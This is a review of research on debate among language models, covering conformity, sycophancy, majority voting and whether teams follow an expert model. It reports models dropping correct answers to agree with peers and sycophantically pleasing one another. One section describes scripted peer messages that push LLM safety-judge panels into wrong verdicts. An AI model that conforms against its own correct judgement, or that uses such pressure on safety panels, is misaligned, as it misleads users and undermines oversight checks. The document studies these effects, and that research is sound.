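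A second experiment, held online, included groups of 100. When the early answers were wrong, these groups eventually recovered on easy questions but not on difficult ones. However, on questions that most people got wrong when working alone, 30% of majorities were right when people could see earlier answers, compared with 9% when they could not. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early votes for the right answer may have led later participants to notice something they would otherwise have missed. If so, part of the gain came from people rethinking the question rather than deferring.

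## Debates between strong and weak language models

In a *multi-agent debate*, each language model first answers the question alone. In every later round, it receives its own last response and the others' responses, including their reasoning, and gives an updated answer. Members who answer in turn, by contrast, see only the answers given before theirs. After the last round, the group takes a majority vote. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this form of debate in 2023, using copies of a single model.

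Every model in a debate, strong or weak, gets the same instruction to treat the others' reasoning as extra advice, examine every solution and answer again. The instruction doesn't tell any model to defer, so a debate tests what happens when all of them are invited to revise their answers. A majority vote over the first answers, which the models give independently, provides a baseline for each debate. Because the models also read each other's reasoning, some of the changes they make are not deference.

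### Ten groups of three

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed every possible group of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, models from 2023 and 2024. Alone, the models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% respectively on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each group debated for two rounds on 100 questions each from MMLU, CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and the researchers repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate, in percent. A dagger marks a change of more than twice its standard error.

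| Group | MMLU | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 81.4 → 82.2 | 75.6 → 74.8 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 82.6 → 81.0 | 74.8 → 74.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 82.8 → 80.8 | 74.6 → 72.4 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 65.0 → 68.0 | 66.2 → 64.4 | 88.4 → 92.8 † |
| 1 of each | 57.8 → 63.4 | 66.6 → 65.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 † |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 65.8 → 58.8 † | 62.4 → 59.4 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
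| 3 Llama | 61.6 → 57.8 | 63.0 → 58.6 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 51.8 → 43.6 † | 58.2 → 50.2 | 82.6 → 75.8 † |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 40.0 → 28.0 † | 53.4 → 46.8 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 33.6 → 24.4 † | 44.4 → 39.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, but only seven changes, five falls and two rises, are clearly larger than the noise. The rise from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU for the group with one of each model is only one and a half times its standard error. This calculation treats the two votes as independent samples, but both were on the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might detect smaller changes. On CommonSenseQA, accuracy fell for all ten groups, though no single fall is clearly larger than the noise.

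Wynn and colleagues conclude that debate can reduce accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Their results support this for a group of two Llamas and a Mistral, which lost 8.2 points on MMLU and 6.8 on GSM8K, but not for groups with two GPTs, where no change exceeded 2.2 points. Three Llamas debating among themselves also lost 3 to 4 points on each test, so the Mistral may not be responsible for the whole loss.

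The seven mixed groups took three tests each, and after debate they scored below their best member alone in 20 of the 21 cases. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU after debate but still scored 19 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

The scores also show that these votes gave some members more weight than others. With one GPT and two Mistrals, the vote before debate was right on 90.2% of the GSM8K questions. Two of the three can be right only if at least one Mistral is. Each Mistral is right 34% of the time, so this can happen on at most about 68% of questions. On many of the other questions, all three must have given different answers and GPT's must have won the tie. Debate can remove this advantage if one Mistral adopts the other's wrong answer, because the two can then outvote GPT. Ties may also explain why the group with one of each model started so low on MMLU. It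 scored 57.8% before debate, while the group with a second Mistral in place of the much stronger Llama scored 65.8%. Part of the mixed group's later rise may be a recovery from that low start.

### Which models give way

Wynn and colleagues found that models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model had given it. For a strong model, this is partly because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, which makes revising riskier for it than for a weak model. A model that is right on 83 questions out of 100 loses accuracy unless it corrects wrong answers at about five times the rate at which it drops right ones. A model that is right on 34 can maintain its accuracy even if it drops right answers at almost twice the rate at which it corrects wrong ones.

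Stronger models may be less likely to adopt a wrong answer from their peers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested twelve open models on questions that each model had already answered correctly, this time showing it the answers of seven scripted peers who all chose the same wrong option. The two models with at most 4 billion parameters switched to the wrong option 27.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the six models with 7 to 14 billion and 7.1% for the four with 27 billion or more. The fourfold difference between the smallest and largest groups depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which switched 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%.

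Across all twelve models, the correlation between size and conformity was −0.47, which was not statistically significant. When the models reasoned before answering, average conformity halved and the correlation became −0.78, which was significant. Soffer and colleagues attribute the effect of size to ability, because larger models solve more of the tasks and each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it.

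Smaller models also accept more good advice. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave models answers from six peers that were either all correct or all wrong.

| Model | Right answers lost when peers are wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 14.7% | 35.9% |
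| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0% | 29.0% |

Qwen2-7B followed its peers almost regardless of whether they were right. Qwen2-72B accepted right answers about twice as often as wrong ones, and Llama-3.1-405B almost three times as often. The larger models also changed their answers less often.

If weaker models defer more without being told to, giving every model the same invitation to revise its answer produces a useful imbalance in deference. Becker and colleagues found the same pattern in people, with less accurate participants revising more. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, observed it in pairs of models working on mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy over five tests rose from 38.8% to 54.8% by the fifth round when it debated the stronger Qwen3-4B, but only from 36.9% to 39.8% when it debated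 a copy of itself. On GSM8K, the weaker model in the unequal pair improved from 82.8% to 87.3%, while the stronger one stayed at about 90.5%. Qiao and colleagues measured individual answers and took no vote. Someone who knew which model was stronger could have used its answers from the start.

In some debates, models rarely yield to one another. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) finds that members kept their initial choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons on opinion questions, which have no right answer.

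### Yielding to the wrong member

In a group of three or more, the effect of deference also depends on whom the weak models yield to. Soffer and colleagues replaced some of the seven wrong peers with correct ones. The smallest models' conformity was 27.8% with no correct peer, 29.2% with one and 25.2% with two. It dropped to 15.2% with three and to 3.5% with four, when the wrong answer was in the minority. These models seem to have followed the majority, which gives a single reliable peer little influence.

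When a group of three models votes on a yes-no question, the result stays the same if the lone dissenter joins the majority. It changes only when a member of the majority switches to the dissenter's answer, and this can make the group less accurate even if the weak models do most of the switching.

Take again one system that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Suppose that a lone dissenter never moves, and that a member of the majority goes over to it 20% of the time if weak and 5% of the time if strong, whichever side is right. When the strong system dissents, switching gains the group

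(0.144 − 0.036) × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.039.

The first bracket is the probability that the strong system is right and outvoted, minus the probability that it is wrong and outvoted. The second is the probability that at least one weak system goes over. When a weak system dissents, either the strong system or its weak ally may go over, and the group loses

(0.432 − 0.048) × (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 0.092.

Group accuracy falls from 0.792 to 0.739, although the weak systems switch four times as readily as the strong one. If the weak systems switched only to the strong system's answers, the loss would shrink to 0.019 and group accuracy would rise to 0.812. The weak systems need to defer to the right member, but they cannot tell from a debate which member that is.

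*SLMJury* (2026) tested debates among small models acting as judges. The best mixed trio scored 84.5% after debate, below the 87.8% that its strongest member, Qwen3-4B, scored alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B debating each other scored 87.0%. When the copies initially disagreed, the one with the right verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases.

### A wrong answer without a speaker

Hu and Qu found that conformity tests also pick up reactions to repeated text. In a further test, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters read a wrong answer asserted either in repeated, unattributed lines or by differently named speakers. The wrong answer was less persuasive when its source was named. A single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of the models' correct answers, while a single named speaker overturned 51.3%. With six lines or six speakers, the figures were 74.7% and 62.7%.

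Whether the text looked like evidence mattered more. In a related test, six bare assertions overturned 97.0% of right answers, but only 52.0% when the prompt labeled them an unrelated random string. When the models switched to a wrong answer in the main experiment, they gave it an average probability of 0.92, so a debate that weighted votes by confidence would have trouble discounting these mistakes.

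Hu and Qu found that in three small Qwen2.5 models, the share of right answers overturned by unattributed lines in the prompt rose with size: 62.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, 73.3% at 3 billion and 91.8% at 7 billion. The largest model they tested had only 9 billion parameters, so this doesn't contradict the low conformity of models with 27 billion or more. It suggests that among small models, greater size gives little protection against conformity, and that their high conformity may be more a reaction to text in the prompt than deference to peers.

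The source of an answer still has some influence on whether models defer to it. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and then showed them a unanimous wrong majority. The models followed it 16.4% of the time if the peers were also in Group Blue and 4.2% if they were in "Group Green", compared with 13.3% when nobody had a label. The colours carried no information about reliability, so deferring selectively by colour could improve accuracy only by luck.

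### Debate compared with voting

Debate takes several times as many model calls as a single answer, but in *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) it was less accurate than a vote over the first answers. The paper tested five copies of the same model on seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Most of debate's advantage over a single model therefore comes from having several answers to count.

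The results varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. On simple arithmetic, Qwen's vote scored 99% and the best form of debate scored 76%. On the other six tests combined, the vote scored 73.2% and that form of debate scored 73.4%. Llama's vote still led by about two points on those six tests.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how each copy updates its beliefs. A copy gives each possible answer a weight and chooses answers in proportion to the weights. Whenever it sees a peer give an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight. Suppose the weights sum to A and a share p of them is on the right answer. The copy now sees n answers, each of which is right with probability p. The expected share on the right answer becomes

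(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

Individual debates move towards or away from the correct answer, but the average across debates does not change. Such a process is called a *martingale*. The vote can still become less accurate, because the copies' answers grow more alike.

If the peers are right with a different probability q, the expected share becomes (pA + qn) / (A + n), which lies between p and q. Weak members improve and strong members get worse, as in DeGroot's model of opinion averaging when everyone updates their opinion. The calculation assumes that the copies react only to how many peers gave each answer, so a model that can recognise a good argument could do better.

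Choi and colleagues also tried two uniform rules for following the majority. Under one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority, and under the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to about 76.3%, just below the vote's 76.9%. The rules seem to have helped mainly by making the debate work more like the vote.

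All of these groups consisted of copies, some with different assigned roles, so they provide little evidence about members of unequal reliability. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested how well pairs of different models found errors in GPT-4's responses, and argue that debate fails because of how it is usually set up. They compared a debate that seeks consensus with a "collaborative" one, in which the debaters supply missing evidence, back it with exact quotations and point out weaknesses in their own claims. A judge, the same model as the first debater, then decides. The table gives average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 combines how many of the errors a model finds with how many of its reported errors are real, and gives more weight to finding errors.

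| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Consensus debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 62.4 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 62.4 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

In Chen and colleagues' results, consensus debate scored 5 to 7 points above the two members' average for both pairs that included Mistral-Small (averages 71.7 and 69.8), though they describe it as landing close to the average. In a separate single run, it also beat a simple vote for both pairs, by 75.0 to 70.1 and 78.6 to 69.1. When one member is much weaker, giving each an equal vote reduces accuracy, and a discussion in which the weaker member yields more can recover some of the loss.

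The collaborative debate beat the better member in two of the three pairs. It also beat a vote over fourteen answers from GPT-4o-mini or from Llama, using a similar number of tokens. In both pairs with Mistral-Small, the judge was the stronger model, so the better member decided the final answer. On GSM8K, where there was little room for improvement, collaborative debate between two smaller models scored 90.6%, compared with 90.8% for repeated answers from the better one.

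### Voting after a shared message

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested whether a final vote protects a group from members who were misled. Six open models judged whether content was safe, and the panel flagged an item if at least four called it unsafe. Each model judged every item alone and then again after reading a message from six scripted peers, who either abstained or all gave the same wrong verdict. The table shows how often the models and the panel flagged harmless items.

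| Condition | Average model | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Peers wrongly say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Majority voting reduced false alarms in the first two conditions but made them universal in the third. The panel's error rate matched the rate predicted from the individual error rates, assuming the models err independently after reading the message. The message made most of the models wrong most of the time, so majority voting amplified their error, just as it amplifies accuracy when most models are usually right. Panels of three did no better, with false-alarm rates between 99.6% and 100%.

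On harmful items, where the wrong message was "safe", the majority vote protected the panel. The average model's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Only one of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B, often followed peers that answered "safe", so the other five could outvote it. A majority vote can stay accurate when a minority of its members defer, even if they defer almost every time.

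The choice of models for a panel matters because some are much easier to mislead than others. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, being told that harmless content was unsafe changed 78% to 95% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, depending on the data set, but only 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1-mini's. GPT-4o-mini was the strong member in Wynn and colleagues' groups, so the model that is most reliable when answering alone can still be easy to mislead.

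The scripted peers were unanimous and every model read the same message, which is harsher than most debates. But members of a debate also read nearly the same transcript before they vote. The panel flagged all of the harmless items when it counted the verdicts its members gave after the message. It would have flagged 21.6% of them had it counted the verdicts they gave before it.

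## Debates in which each model's agreeableness is set

A developer who wants only some members of a debate to yield can give each model its own instructions. Binwei Yao and co-authors did this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of sycophancy between models. They wrote eight prompts of increasing sycophancy and tested every pairing.

At level 1, the prompt tells a model to put accuracy first, even if that means disagreeing. At level 5, it tells the model to look for common ground, and at level 8, to make pleasing the other models its main goal, even if that makes its answers less accurate. The scale therefore varies the priority given to accuracy as well as deference, so a model could be less accurate at level 8 even if it yielded no more often than at lower levels.

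The debaters were Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, two open models, and each debate lasted five rounds. Counting "no prompt" as a ninth setting, there are 81 ways to pair Qwen with Llama and 45 ways to pair Qwen with a copy of itself. Yao and co-authors also ran debates with three models and debates in which a judge picked one debater's answer.

| Pair, on CommonsenseQA | No prompt | Worst setting | Best setting | No prompt, with a judge |
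|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwens | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% | 86.65% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% | 86.49% |

The prompts lowered accuracy more than they raised it. These percentages are consistent with a test of 1,221 questions. On a test of that size, the two Qwen models answered three more questions correctly under the best setting than with no prompt, and 20 fewer under the worst. Qwen and Llama answered 13 more correctly under their best setting and 25 fewer under their worst. A single model answering alone scored 85.5%. No setting brought either pair up to that level, but adding a judge did.

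The largest gap between best and worst settings was 5.9 points, for Llama and Qwen on MMLU-Pro. The worst settings usually had highly sycophantic debaters.

### What the sycophancy measures capture

Yao and co-authors also measured how often a disagreement fails to end in the right answer, which they call the disagreement collapse rate. A debate can fail because the models defer too much and agree on a wrong answer, or because they defer too little and never agree, so a high rate does not by itself mean that the models yield too readily. For two Qwens on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 81.7% without a judge and 41.3% with one. A judge that must choose between the debaters' answers can't do much when both have settled on the same mistake, so many of the failures without a judge were probably unresolved disagreements.

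The paper's strongest evidence that sycophancy causes errors is a correlation of 0.90 between a debater's sycophancy score and how often it dropped right answers during a disagreement. Some of that correlation arises because the two measures overlap. GPT-5-mini scored the transcripts by looking for models that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning, and a model that drops a right answer for its opponent's wrong one has usually done something very similar.

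### Is a mixture best?

Yao and co-authors conclude that the best debates combine "peacemakers" (agreeable models) with "troublemakers" (disagreeable ones). Their CommonsenseQA results only partly support this. The best three-model setting had one agreeable model and two disagreeable ones, but the best of the 81 pairings of Qwen and Llama had two disagreeable models.

Picking the highest of many scores also favours lucky ones. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so the result on a borderline question could change from run to run. Suppose one question in ten was a toss-up and each setting had one run. Even if all the settings were equally good, the best and worst of 81 settings would typically differ by about 2.2 points, and the best and worst of 45 by about 2.0. The actual differences were 3.1 and 1.9 points. The general trend is more believable than any single high score.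 Accuracy tended to fall as sycophancy rose, and the two Qwens did worst when both were peacemakers.

The experiment provides little evidence about unequal reliability, because Qwen and Llama score nearly the same on CommonsenseQA and only 3.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro. When two models are this close, group accuracy hardly depends on which one defers.

The most informative comparison would be between a setting in which only the stronger model is agreeable and one in which only the weaker model is. Yao and co-authors plot the pairings as colours on a grid, and their text does not give the accuracy for either setting. On CommonsenseQA, the best pairing was two disagreeable models, so neither of these settings was the best there.

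### Ten identical models

If all the members are copies of one model, no member has a more reliable one to defer to. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave each copy in a team of ten two chances to revise its answer after reading the other nine copies' answers. They did not adjust the copies' agreeableness, but the prompt warned that the others might be wrong. In a control condition, each copy revised twice without seeing any other copy's answer. The tests were GSM-Hard (school mathematics with unusually large numbers) and a set of difficult MMLU subjects. The table gives the accuracy of the ten copies' final vote.

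| Model | GSM-Hard, debate | GSM-Hard, revising alone | Hard MMLU, debate | Hard MMLU, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate did worse than revising alone in all six comparisons, although neither of Llama's differences was statistically significant. Compared with an independent vote, debate had mixed results on GSM-Hard. Ministral's vote fell from 27.7% before the debate to 20.7% after it. Qwen's rose from at most 39.7%, the share of questions on which at least one of its ten first answers was right, to 58.8%. But Qwen reached 61.0% by revising alone, so the improvement came from reconsidering the problem.

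Showing each Qwen two peers instead of nine made almost no difference to accuracy (59.7% on GSM-Hard and 60.7% on the MMLU questions). Accuracy also varied little across the 45 settings for two Qwens in Yao and co-authors' experiment. Among equally reliable models, how much they influence each other seems to matter less than whether they debate at all.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the damage to sycophancy, which they report at rates as high as 85.5% in these teams. The rate is hard to interpret because it includes copies of a model that had held the majority's answer all along. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, it was 94% to 97%, although only 2% to 6% of answers changed in a round. Debate helped this model on the MMLU questions, where it scored 90%, compared with 86% for an independent vote and 87% for revising alone. But there were only 100 questions, and on GSM-Hard debate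 scored one point less than the independent vote.

They also tested teams of two different models, with five copies of each. Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard after debate, lower than ten copies of either model. The mixed team was already behind before the models could defer to each other. At least one of its ten initial answers was right on only 19.3% of questions, compared with 39.7% for ten Qwens and 45.3% for ten Llamas.

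### One strong model and two weak ones

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, used models with a much wider gap in reliability. Each team had two copies of a weak model and one stronger model. The members spoke in turn for four rounds, and the team's answer was the majority choice among their last answers. The researchers paired each of five weak models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the ten combinations on 798 multiple-choice questions. Alone, the weak models averaged 41.3% accuracy and the strong ones 62.3%.

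Their prompts were closer to a deference policy than Yao and co-authors' were. They told agreeable models to accommodate others' reasoning and move towards compromise if a disagreement persisted, and disagreeable models to challenge flaws and keep their answers unless they saw strong evidence against them. The strong model always spoke last in these debates. The last two columns of the table show the paper's average results for each strong model.

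| Setting | All teams | Teams with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Teams with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 62.3% | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| Debate, no prompts | 66.4% | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Weak models agreeable | 66.4% | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| Weak models disagreeable | 64.0% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Strong model agreeable | 61.3% | 57.1% | 65.5% |
| Strong model disagreeable | 68.1% | 61.9% | 74.2% |

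Telling the strong model to be agreeable lowered the team's accuracy by 5.1 points, while giving the weak models the same instruction did not lower it. Making the strong model disagreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from the teams with Gemini 3 Flash, which was 31 points more accurate than its weak partners. The teams with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only 11 points more accurate than its partners, barely improved.

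In ordinary debates, teams with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored nine points higher than that model alone, whereas teams with Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly lower than that model alone. Xu and colleagues did not test models revising their answers alone, so some of the nine points may come from having four chances to answer. A vote on independent answers would have been easy to beat, because the weak copies answered without randomness. They would nearly always have agreed with each other and outvoted the strong model, leaving the team at about 41%.

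Xu and colleagues also combined agreeable weak models with a disagreeable strong one. When the strong and weak models started with different answers and the team chose one of them, it chose the strong model's answer 71.4% of the time, up from 68.4% when only the strong model had a prompt. However, accuracy fell slightly, from 68.1% to 67.2%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak models had something useful to contribute, but they report no significance test for this small difference.

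Letting the strong model speak first could give a similar benefit without any prompts. Teams scored 68.8% when it spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

The results also depended on how the prompts were worded. The researchers tried a shorter prompt with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash that only told a model to have high or low agreeableness. The team scored 74.4% with no agreeableness prompt, 74.2% with a disagreeable strong model and 71.3% with an agreeable one. The shorter prompt therefore reproduced the harm from an agreeable strong model but not the gain from a disagreeable one.

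### The experiment that is missing

The strong model and the weak ones can each be prompted to be agreeable, prompted to be disagreeable, or given no prompt, and Xu and colleagues tested six of the nine possible combinations. They did not test teams where all models were agreeable, teams where all were disagreeable, or teams with an agreeable strong model and disagreeable weak ones. As a rough guess, these teams would score about 61.3%, 65.7% and 58.9% respectively if the effects of the separate prompts added up. Adding the effects in the same way predicts 68.0% for a team with agreeable weak models and a disagreeable strong one, and that team actually scored 67.2%.

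A full experiment would run all nine combinations with models about 30 points apart, and again with equally reliable models. It would also need teams with two strong models and one weak one, because the strong model was always in the minority in Xu and colleagues' teams. The weak members should be different models, so that they don't cast the same vote twice. Each member would record an answer before the debate, and members would either speak at the same time or go first equally often. The researchers could then compare every team with its independent vote, its best member and the same models revising alone.

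The prompts used to set agreeableness would have to affect when a model gives up its answer and as little else as possible. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) cites a finding by Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu that common descriptions of low agreeableness, such as "cold" and "harsh", also carry a negative tone. Prompts can also change what models say much more than what they decide. In debates on opinion questions in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, debaters reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10% to 19% under hostile ones, but they rarely changed their choices. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), telling debaters to be sycophantic or the opposite had almost no effect on accuracy on a graduate-level science test, with 84 to 86 of 126 answers correct in every case.

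The agreeable and disagreeable prompts may not be equally strong. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) suggests that asking for more agreeableness does little because training has already made models cooperative. That could explain why Xu and colleagues' weak models gained nothing from the agreeable prompt, but not why their strong models became much easier to sway. Before the debates, researchers could measure how each prompt changes each model's resistance and receptivity by testing the model with scripted peers that are right half the time.

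If two settings give different results on 15% of questions, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy takes about 3,000 questions (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level). Detecting the eight-point difference that Xu and colleagues' results suggest between the two mirrored settings would take about 200. To keep luck from inflating the score of the best of the nine combinations, the researchers should choose it on one half of the questions and score it on the other. If one of the uniform policies did as well as that combination, developers could give every model the same instruction without first finding out which is strongest.

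## Model teams told which member is the expert

Knowing which model is strongest helps a team only if the other models follow it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by having teams of four language models discuss a problem and telling some teams which member was the expert. The researchers conclude that teams fail to match their expert even when they know which member that is. The results support this well on ranking tasks, but much less clearly on standard AI tests.

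Each model first answered alone and then stated its answer to the team. The team held four rounds of discussion, each in a new random speaking order, and then every model gave a final answer. The most common final answer became the team's answer, with ties broken at random. The expert therefore had one vote in four and could rarely win unless another member adopted its answer.

### Finding the expert and following it

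Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In Lost at Sea and NASA Moon Survival, a team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire or a crash landing on the Moon. The team's error is the number of places each item is from its position in an official ranking, added up over all the items, so a random ranking has an expected error of about 75. In Student Body President, a team ranks four candidates, and the information that all members share suggests the wrong order.

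The researchers made one member of each team the expert by giving it either the official reasoning about every item or all the hidden facts about the candidates. Teams consisted of only GPT-4o-mini, only Claude 3.5 Haiku, or two copies of each, and 30 teams did each task under each condition.

Pappu and colleagues split a team's shortfall relative to its expert into two parts. The *identification gap* is how much better teams do when they are told who the expert is. The *leveraging gap* is how much worse those teams still do than the expert answering alone. The table gives average errors, so lower is better.

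| Task | Team not told | Its expert alone | Team told | Its expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 21.4 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.1 | 15.0 | 25.4 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

On Lost at Sea, the team's error was 55.6% above the expert's when the team didn't know who the expert was, and 58.6% above it when the team did. These percentages seem to be averages over individual teams, which would explain why they differ from the ratios in the table. Telling teams who the expert was did not increase their error, which fell slightly. The experts in those runs also happened to do better, and both changes are small enough to be chance. The identification gap is about 1 place and the leveraging gap is about 11. On the Moon task, telling the team made no difference.

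Teams told which member was the expert also received strong instructions in their prompt to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change an item only for a clear reason, and avoid compromising or averaging.

On the Student Body President task, by contrast, teams that had not been told which member was the expert did worse than a random ranking, which has an expected error of 5, because the shared information misled them. Telling them reduced their error by 1.6 points but still left them about 2 points behind the expert, so finding the expert mattered nearly as much as following it.

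A team of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, which shows that discussion doesn't damage an answer when everyone has the same information. Discussion could still do damage when members disagree, which this comparison barely tests because four experts have little to disagree about.

The researchers also divided the expert information among all four members and told the team who knew what. Here no member had all the information, and the researchers compared the team with a single model that did. On Student Body President, the excess error fell from 66% to 17%, which was within one standard error of zero. On the Moon task, it fell only from 113% to 110%.

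### Experts chosen from the answer key

Pappu and colleagues then gave mixed teams of stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions from each of five tests. The tests were MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics). The "perfect picker" in the table is right whenever at least one member's own judgement is right.

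| Test | Independent vote | Team not told | Team told | Best single model | Perfect picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

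The paper's largest shortfall, 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, comes from teams that had not been told who the expert was. They scored 28.0%, compared with 47.5% for the perfect picker, and the shortfall is the difference as a share of the picker's score. The paper's conclusion nevertheless gives the shortfall as 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is". Teams that had been told fell short by about 24% on Humanity's Last Exam and by between 4% and 7% on the other four tests.

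Teams told which member was the expert also beat the best single model on four of the five tests, by 5 points on GPQA, 8 on SimpleQA, 7 on Humanity's Last Exam and 1.5 on MATH-500. Each score is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3 to 5 points, so only the overall pattern is reliable.

The comparison with the best single model makes the told teams look better than they should. The researchers used the answer key to choose the expert for each question, naming a model that had answered correctly whenever there was one. A team that always copied the named model would have been right on every question that at least one member had answered correctly. No real team could get such a label, and even with it the teams lost 11.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

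On these tests, finding the expert was often a bigger problem than following it. Telling the team which member was the expert closed 9 of the 11.3 points between the team that wasn't told and the perfect picker on SimpleQA, 12 of 16 on MATH-500 and 7 of 12.8 on GPQA. It closed 8 of 19.5 on Humanity's Last Exam and none of the 5.8 on MMLU-Pro. The claim that teams mainly fail to follow experts they have found therefore fits the survival rankings better than these tests.

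The wording of the instruction may explain part of this. An automatic search for better prompts produced one for SimpleQA that described the expert's initial answer as "known to be correct", and teams that read it came within 2.3 points of the perfect picker. On the Moon task, a prompt from the same search instructed teams to copy the expert exactly. Their error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, which removed two-thirds of the excess over the expert's 13.6. Pappu and colleagues take the remaining third as evidence that the problem lies in deliberation rather than the wording. But the improvement also shows that the models can follow an expert much more closely than they normally do.

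Even the teams that had to find their own expert beat an independent vote on all five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. The vote scored 14%, but the team scored 28% after discussion. The weaker models probably moved a good deal towards GPT-5's answers, either because they deferred to it or because its reasoning persuaded them.

### How the teams talked

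To find out why the ranking teams fell short, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro read the transcripts of told teams and label how members handled disagreements with the expert. It counted how often the other members yielded because of the expert's status and how often they proposed a middle position. It also counted how often the expert held firm and how often the expert gave way. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

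In one Moon conversation, the expert argued against moving a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another model called these points valid but then suggested moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

On the Moon task, teams whose members yielded more often came closer to the expert's accuracy (a correlation of −0.44 with the shortfall from that accuracy). Teams did worse when members compromised more often (0.55) and when the expert gave way more often (0.58). The pattern was stronger on Student Body President. On Lost at Sea, none of the correlations was statistically significant, and teams whose experts held firm more often tended to have a larger shortfall, unlike on the other two tasks.

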